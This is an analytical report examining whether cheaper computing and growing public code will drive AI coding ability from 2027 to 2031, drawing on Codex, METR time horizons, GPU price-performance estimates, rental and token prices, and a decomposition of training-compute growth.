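# Falling compute costs and the growth of public code as drivers of AI coding ability, 2027 to 2031

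## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A code model is a language model that its developers have trained wholly or partly on source code, and that people use to write, repair or explain software. An early and influential example was Codex, which OpenAI described in 2021 and which became the basis of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code while a programmer types. Code models have since gone from finishing single functions to carrying out whole software projects. A common explanation for this progress is that computing keeps getting cheaper and public source code keeps growing. People also use this explanation to forecast that the models will keep improving. For the five years from December 2026 to the end of 2031, that forecast combines several claims that need separate evidence, even though it can sound almost self-evident.

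### The claim as researchers put it in 2022

Ernst and Bavota (2022), two software engineering researchers, made the forecast in *AI-driven Development Is Here*, a magazine column for practitioners. They observed that the training data available for code tasks was increasing every day, as was the power of GPUs, the chips used to train most models. Together, they wrote, these advances "are expected to substantially improve the support" that coding assistants give developers.

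The sentence contains no date or quantity, and it concerns what chips can do, not what they cost. Ernst and Bavota left cost as an open question. They asked whether the improvements would be affordable, whether their effect on the climate would be acceptable, and whether people without data centres would have access to them. Anyone who repeats the forecast with "cheaper" added has assumed part of the answer.

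As evidence of past progress, they cited the growth of OpenAI's models from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. They called this a simple proxy, and it is a weak one, since parameter count measures a model's size and the forecast is about its coding ability. They were more careful about data, warning that much public code is student work, one-off experiments or code with bugs in it, and that an assistant can be no better than the code it learns from.

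In *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, OpenAI researchers Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) similarly called human coding innovation "an essential data input" for more powerful tools. They also wondered whether programmers who rely on such tools would learn and invent less. If so, the models could weaken one source of their own improvement.

### How developers make a code model

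Training begins with a very large collection of text, which a program cuts into tokens, the units a model reads. A token covers about three bytes of source code on average, so a line of thirty characters comes to roughly ten tokens. In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this across the whole collection.

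The model's error, also called its loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 produces an error of 0.69 on that token, and 0.9 produces an error of 0.11.

A model that predicts public code well can still write bad programs, because it imitates the code's faults too. Developers therefore train it further. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, covers the sequence from pretraining through fine-tuning on worked examples to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with tests, the model writes several attempts at a programming task. A computer runs each attempt against automatic tests, and the training program makes the successful attempts more probable. This stage needs computing power, tasks and reliable tests, but no finished solutions, and it can continue when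 no new public code is available.

Using the model also takes computing. The developer Anthropic charges for it by the token, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. Many users now run a code model as an agent, meaning that software lets the model issue commands, read the results and try again. A long task can use a great many tokens.

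The unit for counting all this computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training a model. It rises with model size, which is the number of parameters, and with the amount of text. A standard approximation for pretraining is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The stock of public code is all the source code anyone can download at a given date, and the flow is the amount added each year. If the stock were large and the flow small, developers would have plenty to train on today but little reason to expect more from public code by 2031.

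### Codex and its test

Codex is an easy example of these quantities to follow. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues collected 179 GB of unique Python files, each under one megabyte, in May 2020. The files came from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. After they removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, 159 GB remained. At three bytes per token, that is about 53 billion tokens. They trained Codex for 100 billion tokens, so it probably went through the collection about twice.

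The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, and the approximation above gives 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for its training on code. Chen and colleagues reported only that the earlier training on general text took "hundreds of petaflop/s-days" and that the training on code took a similar amount. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the approximation comes to about 83 petaflop/s-days, just below the bottom of their range.

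To find out whether the model's programs worked, they wrote a test called HumanEval. It has 164 problems, each with a short description of a Python function and, on average, 7.7 automatic checks. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. For each problem they drew n = 200 attempts from the model and counted the number c that passed every check. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

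pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one attempt the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. GPT-3, the general model it was built from, solved none. The problems were small. Codex succeeded in 90% of its attempts to add one to every number in a list, but in only 17% of its attempts to sum the odd numbers in even positions.

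Chen and colleagues also trained smaller versions on the same data and found that error followed (N / (5.92 × 10⁷))^−0.13, where N is roughly the number of parameters. A 40-fold increase in parameters, from 300 million to 12 billion, therefore cuts error by about 38%. Over the same range, the HumanEval score rose from 13.2% to 28.8%. The size of such a gain depends heavily on the test. On APPS, a separate collection of programming problems, the largest model solved 4.1% of introductory problems and 0.02% of competition-level problems on the first attempt.

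A further experiment fits poorly with the simple form of the forecast. The team collected about 50,000 problems with tests from programming contests and open-source projects, filtered them, and trained Codex a little more on correct solutions. This extra training used less than a tenth as many tokens as the main training on code, and it raised the score from 28.8% to 37.7%. The team estimated that it let a model match the scores of ordinary Codex models ten to a hundred times its size. Much of the collected material was already public and the quantity of code hardly changed, so the gain came from selecting and checking code.

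### Software work in late 2026

The strongest models now do work that HumanEval does not measure. Scores on that test have passed 95%, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, and scores on harder tests are also nearing the maximum. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real bug reports in public projects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, its successor Fable 5.2, released in November, can work for days on loosely defined problems across several repositories and coordinate hundreds of subagents, each handling part of the job. Anthropic also reports that it scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The Decoder, in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the original FrontierCode as a set of demanding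 tasks under production standards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. METR found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though it thought full automation of AI research unlikely. Ordinary office work is in some ways a harder test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

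A percentage score stops being informative as it nears 100, which is a problem for any five-year forecast. Many researchers therefore use the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In the procedure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt each task, and the times of their successful attempts determine its length. An AI agent then attempts more than a hundred tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its success to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

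That figure describes the difficulty of the work, and an agent usually finishes faster than a person would. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of a new hire's work on tidy, automatically scored problems. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that measurement is getting harder as the models improve, so part of any forecast for 2031 covers horizons that cannot yet be measured well.

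### From dollars to ability

The 2022 claim holds only if cheaper chips and more code improve AI coding ability through a series of steps, and something outside the claim can affect the outcome of each step.

| Step | What to measure | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars buy chips | Price-performance: computing speed per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation | Supply of chips; the kind of arithmetic they perform |
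| Chips give training compute | FLOP spent on training a model | Total spending; how long and how fully the chips run |
| Compute and code lower error | Error on text the model has not seen | Better methods; data other than public code |
| Lower error shows up as ability | Test scores and time horizons | Choice of test; later training; computing during use |

Ernst and Bavota's most obvious omission is spending. A developer that buys four times as many chips at constant prices gets about four times the computing, and a chart of training compute doesn't show whether growth came from higher spending or lower prices. Ernst and Bavota also left out algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same training compute produce a better model. Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain from better methods and call the product effective compute. Finally, Ernst and Bavota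 left out data other than public code, such as ordinary prose, private code, and programming tasks with tests.

Recent evidence suggests that these omissions are large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about models, computing and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also concerns only the change of pace, so growth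 in training compute may still account for much of the progress already under way.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, shows one way AI assistance could have this effect. Participants had to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot covered only one task, but the work produced a more efficient use of computing, so better code models can become a source of algorithmic progress.

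Judging the forecast therefore means asking whether each trend will continue and, separately, how much of the gain in ability it would explain. Suppose that over some period a dollar comes to buy twice as much computing, a developer spends four times as many dollars, and better methods make each unit of computing four times as effective. Effective compute grows 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 times, which is five doublings. Cheaper computing accounts for one of them, so someone who predicted the fall in prices exactly would have explained only a fifth of the growth, measured in doublings. Public code is outside this calculation because it affects the number and quality of training tokens. Comparing its contribution with that of computing requires a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data.

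## Measuring how fast computing gets cheaper

The calculation above assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled. How long that takes depends on the buyer, because some companies buy chips, others rent them by the hour, and programmers pay for tokens. Since 2023 these prices have changed at different rates, and for part of that time in opposite directions.

### Four prices to choose from

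Most long-run studies of price-performance use the purchase price of a chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses purchase prices and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. It adjusts for inflation with the US consumer price index, which shows what else the money could have bought, because nobody publishes a comprehensive price index for AI hardware. The purchase price is the right choice for measuring how fast the hardware itself is improving.

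Smaller developers usually rent chips, priced in dollars per chip per hour. Rental prices respond to shortages within weeks, so they are much more useful for planning next year's budget than for measuring a five-year trend.

The largest developers need whole data centres, and for them the relevant figure is the full cost of owning one. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. That is $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an H100 card alone cost about $26,000 in 2025. A rough hourly cost is then

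cost per hour = capital cost ÷ hours of use + power × electricity price

With five years of constant use and an assumed electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this gives $1.14 for equipment plus $0.13 for electricity, or $1.27 before interest, staff and repairs. A sixth year of use would cut the total to $1.08. The life of the equipment affects the total more than electricity does.

People who use code models but don't train them pay by the token. Comparing token prices across years makes sense only at a fixed level of ability, because today's cheapest model may be better than the best one of two years ago. The price at a fixed level of ability helps estimate what a given piece of work will cost, but it is a poor guide to training costs because it also falls when developers find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model.

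### The trend up to 2021

In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia had released between 2006 and 2021. Its researchers merged two earlier datasets, took each chip's peak speed on 32-bit numbers and fitted an exponential trend to speed per dollar. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year.

The doubling time differed in two smaller groups. It was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning, and 2.95 years for the 57 GPUs with the most speed per dollar in any given month. Epoch AI doubted that machine-learning hardware was improving faster, because the interval for that group ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years and AI laboratories may have moved to better chips over time. It settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three years implausible.

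The fit gave every chip model equal weight, whether it sold in the thousands or the millions. That mattered less when AI was a small part of the market, but by 2023 a handful of chips accounted for most of the spending.

### Weighting chips by sales

In August 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that takes sales into account. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and runs from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter the researchers divided the combined performance of all chips sold by the money spent on them:

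performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums include all the chips, so the chips that buyers spend the most on affect the result most. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and it accounted for $32 billion of the roughly $60 billion that buyers spent. Google's TPU v6e gave 5.88 times as much, but buyers spent only $1.6 billion on it. The average for the quarter was about 2.3, compared with about 0.9 for the first quarter of 2023.

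Performance figures must account for the length of the numbers a chip processes. A chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, though 8-bit numbers are less precise. Counting raw operations would make a chip look twice as good once its designers added an 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI multiplied peak operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 16,000 trillion either way. This measure leaves out the extra speed a developer gains by switching to shorter numbers.

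On this basis, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Without the adjustment for inflation, growth was 45% a year.

Almost all of the growth came in one burst. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell chips made up about 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which gave 23% more than those bought in 2023.

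Growth is about 40% a year when calculated from the first and last quarters alone. The headline figure is higher because it comes from a fitted trend line. The series is flat, jumps and then levels off, and a trend line through a series of that shape is steeper than a line joining its ends.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar rate over a longer period for a narrower group of chips, using data on 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62.3% a year, while release prices rose by 14.8% a year. The paper directly estimates that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, which matches the figure implied by those two rates (1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41). For 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar grew by 31% a year.

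Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so their 41% should be compared with Epoch AI's 45%. The two estimates are close, even though one covers eighteen years and the other three. Their figure is well above the 30% in an earlier Epoch AI study, and they give two reasons for the difference. The earlier study covered a much more varied set of about 170 devices. It also treated the circuits that Nvidia added for AI arithmetic in 2017 as a separate series, whereas they followed the fastest circuits available on each chip.

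Price data is the weak point in these measurements. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the chip models from their per-dollar analysis.

### What the rates mean over five years

If price-performance grows at a yearly rate g, it is multiplied by (1 + g)⁵ over five years. If it doubles every d years, it is multiplied by 2^(5/d) over the same period. The last column of the table shows the number of doublings, the unit used earlier to compare cheaper chips with higher spending and better methods.

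| Estimate | Growth per year | Five-year multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 33% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI 2026, low end of interval | 36% | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI 2026, central | 49% | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI 2026, high end of interval | 66% | 12.6 | 3.7 |

Over five years, the old rate and the new central rate differ by less than one doubling, and even the high end adds only 1.7 doublings to the old rate. A multiple of 4 to 7.5 seems most defensible through the end of 2031. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval would require repeated jumps like Blackwell's, without the flat stretches in between.

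### How the measure goes wrong

The 49% estimate is based on twelve quarters that contain one change of chip generation. Its interval comes from resampling those quarters, which can't show the size or timing of the next jump. If each new generation improved price-performance by a factor of 2.33, as the GB300 did over the H100, annual growth would be 53% with a new generation every two years and 33%, the old rate, with one every three years. The rapid growth that came with Blackwell was slowing by the end of 2025, and the average rose by only 2% to 3% between the last two quarters.

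The average can also change when no chip has improved. Nvidia's H20, designed mainly for export under US restrictions, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and had disappeared from the figures by the last quarter, which raised the average.

Google and Amazon did not sell their own chips directly, so Epoch AI priced them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would have to pay. This explains part of the high figures for Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 (4.38). The effect on the average is small because most of the spending went to Nvidia. Removing these two chips lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about 6%. The effect would be larger if Google's and Amazon's chips took a larger share of the market by 2031.

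Every figure so far also uses peak speed, which chips rarely reach. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an AI model that anyone can download, on Nvidia chips. The theoretical model fit best when it assumed the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. If chips always reach the same share of peak speed, such as 65%, real price-performance grows exactly as fast as the figure calculated from peak speed.

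Useful performance may not stay a constant share of peak speed, and the evidence on which way it will move is mixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew by about 23% a year, far more slowly than 16-bit speed, and that bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8%. If that continues, processors will spend more time waiting for data. Recent figures for running models are better. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing. Agents repeatedly read long histories, which strains memory and the links between chips, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. For that kind of work, growth in peak speed has recently understated progress. Training loads the hardware differently, so the 4.6-fold figure should not be used to forecast training compute.

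The choice of number format can also distort the measure. According to the specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, Nvidia's B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, when the normal ratio is two. Its adjusted score is therefore about 56% higher in the 4-bit format than in the 8-bit format, but a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers doesn't benefit from that difference.

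### What buyers paid in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025, renters benefited from the hardware trend. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average H100 rental price of $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023 and $2.84 for October 2025. A rental dollar therefore bought 2.3 times as much computing after about two years, a gain of roughly 50% a year. Contract prices fell more slowly, from a typical range of $2.65–3.30 to $1.45–1.95, so computing per dollar grew by a little over 30% a year.

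The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). If rents had followed the hardware trend, in which performance per dollar grows 45% a year before adjusting for inflation, the same computing would have cost about $1.45 in March. The actual price was some 60% higher, a gap equal to about fifteen months of progress at that rate. From February, H100s were sold out for customers who wanted them on demand, without a contract.

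Demand was the main cause. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, though it called the demand figures highly uncertain. Parts were also scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of computer memory were on course to reach about five times their level of a year earlier for DDR5 and about four times for LPDDR5. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which tightened the rental market further. SemiAnalysis also reported shortages of the fast memory that AI chips need and of capacity on N3, an advanced production process at the chip manufacturer TSMC.

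Epoch AI's 49% figure reflects almost none of this, because its data end in December 2025 and cover only the price of the chip, not the rest of the server.

Rental prices kept rising through the autumn. IntuitionLabs checked providers' own price lists and found that Amazon's rate for reserved H100 capacity rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. Thunder Compute (2026), a rental company that benefits if its rivals look expensive, reported that three competitors had raised prices on 1 December.

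The rise in rental prices looks steeper on some measures than on others. In mid-October, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group now includes the B300, which Nvidia released in 2025, so part of the increase reflects better hardware. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Tracking a single chip gives a cleaner comparison, and the investor Tunguz cited an index in which the price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks of spring 2026.

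Buyers' costs did not follow the hardware trend in 2026, at least for those who rent on short terms. The big AI laboratories are better protected because they mostly sign contracts of four or five years, but they too pay current prices when they expand. Prices are high at the start of the forecast in December 2026, so if supply catches up before 2031, buyers could gain more than the hardware trend alone would give them. If the shortage gets worse, they will gain less.

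### The price of a token

Tokens have become cheaper much faster than chips. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed test score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines had all come in the most recent year and might not last.

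Newer estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper calculated cost by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it needed to complete a whole test. The price per token alone can mislead, because many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

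The researchers also separated the causes of the decline. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight models. Any company can download an open-weight model and offer it to customers, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The difference between the two rates, a factor of about 1.15, is therefore a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. Dividing 4.6 by the fall in hardware costs leaves a 3.2-fold yearly reduction from better methods, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware explains about a fifth of the overall decline.

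Gundlach and colleagues seem to have made a mistake in their hardware adjustment. They assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which is equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar, but the Epoch AI figure they cite is a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Using that figure would leave a factor of 3.5 for better methods, and using the newer figure of 49% would leave 3.1, so the conclusion still holds.

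Some of the decline in token prices comes from extra spending on training. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or train it on far more text than is compute-optimal. Both make the model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running costs takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A forecaster who adds falling token prices to growing training compute will therefore count some compute twice.

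Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices within market tiers and found much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Models within a tier also improve from year to year, so these figures understate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls. Individual releases can still bring large price cuts. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents · How Founders Use AI*.

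The best available model can still become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model scored highest on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer.

The evidence for code is thin. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, the estimated price decline is 4.7-fold per year, based on only 13 data points. The 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, where a factor below 1 means that prices rose. Until someone publishes costs for many more coding models, forecasters have to use the rate from science and mathematics tests.

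## Working out what cheaper chips add to training runs

A developer gets training compute by paying for time on chips. The amount depends on three quantities:

training compute = dollars spent on chip time × peak FLOP per dollar × share of peak speed achieved

The middle term, price-performance, is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, multiplied by the 3,600 seconds in an hour and divided by the chip's hourly price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same relation in reverse to estimate what known training runs cost.

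Suppose a developer spends $100 million at $2 per chip-hour, which buys 50 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip. If the run achieves 30% of that speed, it uses about 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula uses chip-hours, which combine the number of chips and the length of the run, so using 23,000 chips for 90 days would cost the same as using 46,000 for 45 days. Developers that buy their chips need twice as much money up front for the larger cluster, though they can use it for other work afterwards.

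If chips run at a smaller share of their peak speed during training, that can cancel part of the gain from cheaper chips. Denain and Wu assume a share of 15% to 35% for pretraining. They assume less for reinforcement learning (5% to 20% in their main text, 1% to 10% in their appendix) because much of that stage is spent generating attempts, which uses the hardware less fully. If a developer's average share fell from 25% to 10% as reinforcement learning took up more of the run, the loss would cancel about 2.3 years of price-performance gains at 49% a year.

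### Splitting the growth between spending and prices

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5. Each dollar therefore bought 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as much computing as the year before. This gain includes both cheaper chips and any change in the share of the chips' peak speed that training runs achieve.

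Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

log 1.43 / log 5 = 0.155 / 0.699 = 22%

Using the directly measured 49% a year instead of the remainder gives a share of 25%. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth, and higher spending accounts for nearly all the rest. Frontier training compute doubles 2.3 times a year, and cheaper computing contributes about half of one doubling.

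The direct measurement is safer than the remainder method. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, the remainder method gives a share of 10% to 30% over that interval, while the direct method gives 22% to 29%.

Epoch AI has revised all three rates upwards since it published Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned.

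| Growth per year | *AI in 2030* | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4–5× | 5× |
| Training cost | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3× | 1.49× |
| Cost growth × performance-per-dollar growth | 3.25× | 5.2× |

The older cost and price rates multiply to 3.25, well short of the growth they should explain. The current rates multiply to 5.2, which matches the growth to within rounding. Mixing the two sets, by dividing the current growth rate of 5 by the older cost rate of 2.5, attributes 43% of the growth to cheaper computing, about twice the right figure.

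Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 by physical cause. Speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training runs by 1.53. On a log scale, these account for about 27%, 41% and 33% of the total. The 1.41 measures something different from the 1.43 above, because faster chips usually cost more, so some of their extra speed came from higher spending.

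Longer runs will probably contribute less to the growth in training compute from now on. A developer who trains for too long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If runs stop getting longer, the number of chips would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 a year, rather than 1.69, to make up for it.

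### Five years at constant spending

If a developer spends the same amount on training every year until the end of 2031 and performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, its runs will use 1.49⁵ = 7.3 times as much compute after five years. Frontier runs grew fivefold a year, so they took log 7.3 / log 5 = 1.24 years, or about fifteen months, to grow by that much. If performance per dollar only quadruples over the five years, the gain equals about ten months of frontier growth.

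Suppose spending grows 3.5-fold a year and chips get no cheaper. After five years, training runs are 525 times as large and as expensive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million. A run 525 times as expensive would cost about $260 billion.

### How far cheaper chips cause the spending

The split treats spending and prices as independent, but spending depends partly on prices. A developer may order a larger cluster only because each dollar now buys more compute, in which case part of the extra spending is an effect of cheaper chips.

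Economists measure this response as the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is one, total spending stays the same as the price falls, and if it is higher, spending rises. The second case is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient engines would increase Britain's use of coal. At an elasticity of e, a 1.49-fold gain in computing per dollar raises the quantity bought by a factor of 1.49ᵉ, so cheaper chips explain e times their direct share. They would explain all of the fivefold growth only if the elasticity were about 4.

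Most of the evidence concerns tokens, and most of it points to much lower elasticities. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities just above one and saw limited scope for a Jevons effect. *State of AI* (2026) examined use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that demand responded weakly to price overall, with some sign of a Jevons effect for very cheap, fast models.

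Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the consulting firm Bain which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. If price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5, but models also improved and gained users that year, so 2.5 is an upper limit. When OpenAI discounted two models for less than three weeks in summer 2026, daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other 13.8-fold. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, most of the share they gained came from other companies, so these increases are weak evidence about total demand. Coding agents went from using 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, as quality-adjusted prices fell. However, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives estimates that differ even on whether lower prices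 raise or reduce the number of tokens per request.

Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations* (August 2026) pointed out that chip rental prices had recovered while token prices fell, and took this as tentative evidence that cheap tokens were creating enough new use to keep chips in demand. That is plausible, but it concerns cheaper tokens, and token prices fell mostly because of better methods, not cheaper hardware.

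The timing also suggests that chip prices did not have a large effect. Performance per dollar was barely improving in 2023, yet the total computing power of AI chips sold grew roughly sixfold that year, according to Epoch AI's trends page. In 2026 spending again rose sharply while chip rental prices were going up. Revenue explains the recent rise better. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

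An elasticity just above one leaves the share attributed to cheaper chips at about a quarter. Responses to lower prices are usually stronger in the long run, because companies need time to build products around a cheaper input, so a share between a quarter and two-fifths seems reasonable. Even the Bain figure would raise the share to only about 60%.

### How long spending can keep growing

*AI in 2030* concluded that current trends could continue to 2030, when the largest runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI considered investment the main uncertainty.

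Investment has grown quickly since then. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

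The spending has strained the four companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), although slowing growth in search advertising also worried investors. In July the credit-rating agency Moody's had warned that spending plans could threaten credit quality at six companies, including these four (The Daily Upside, *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*).

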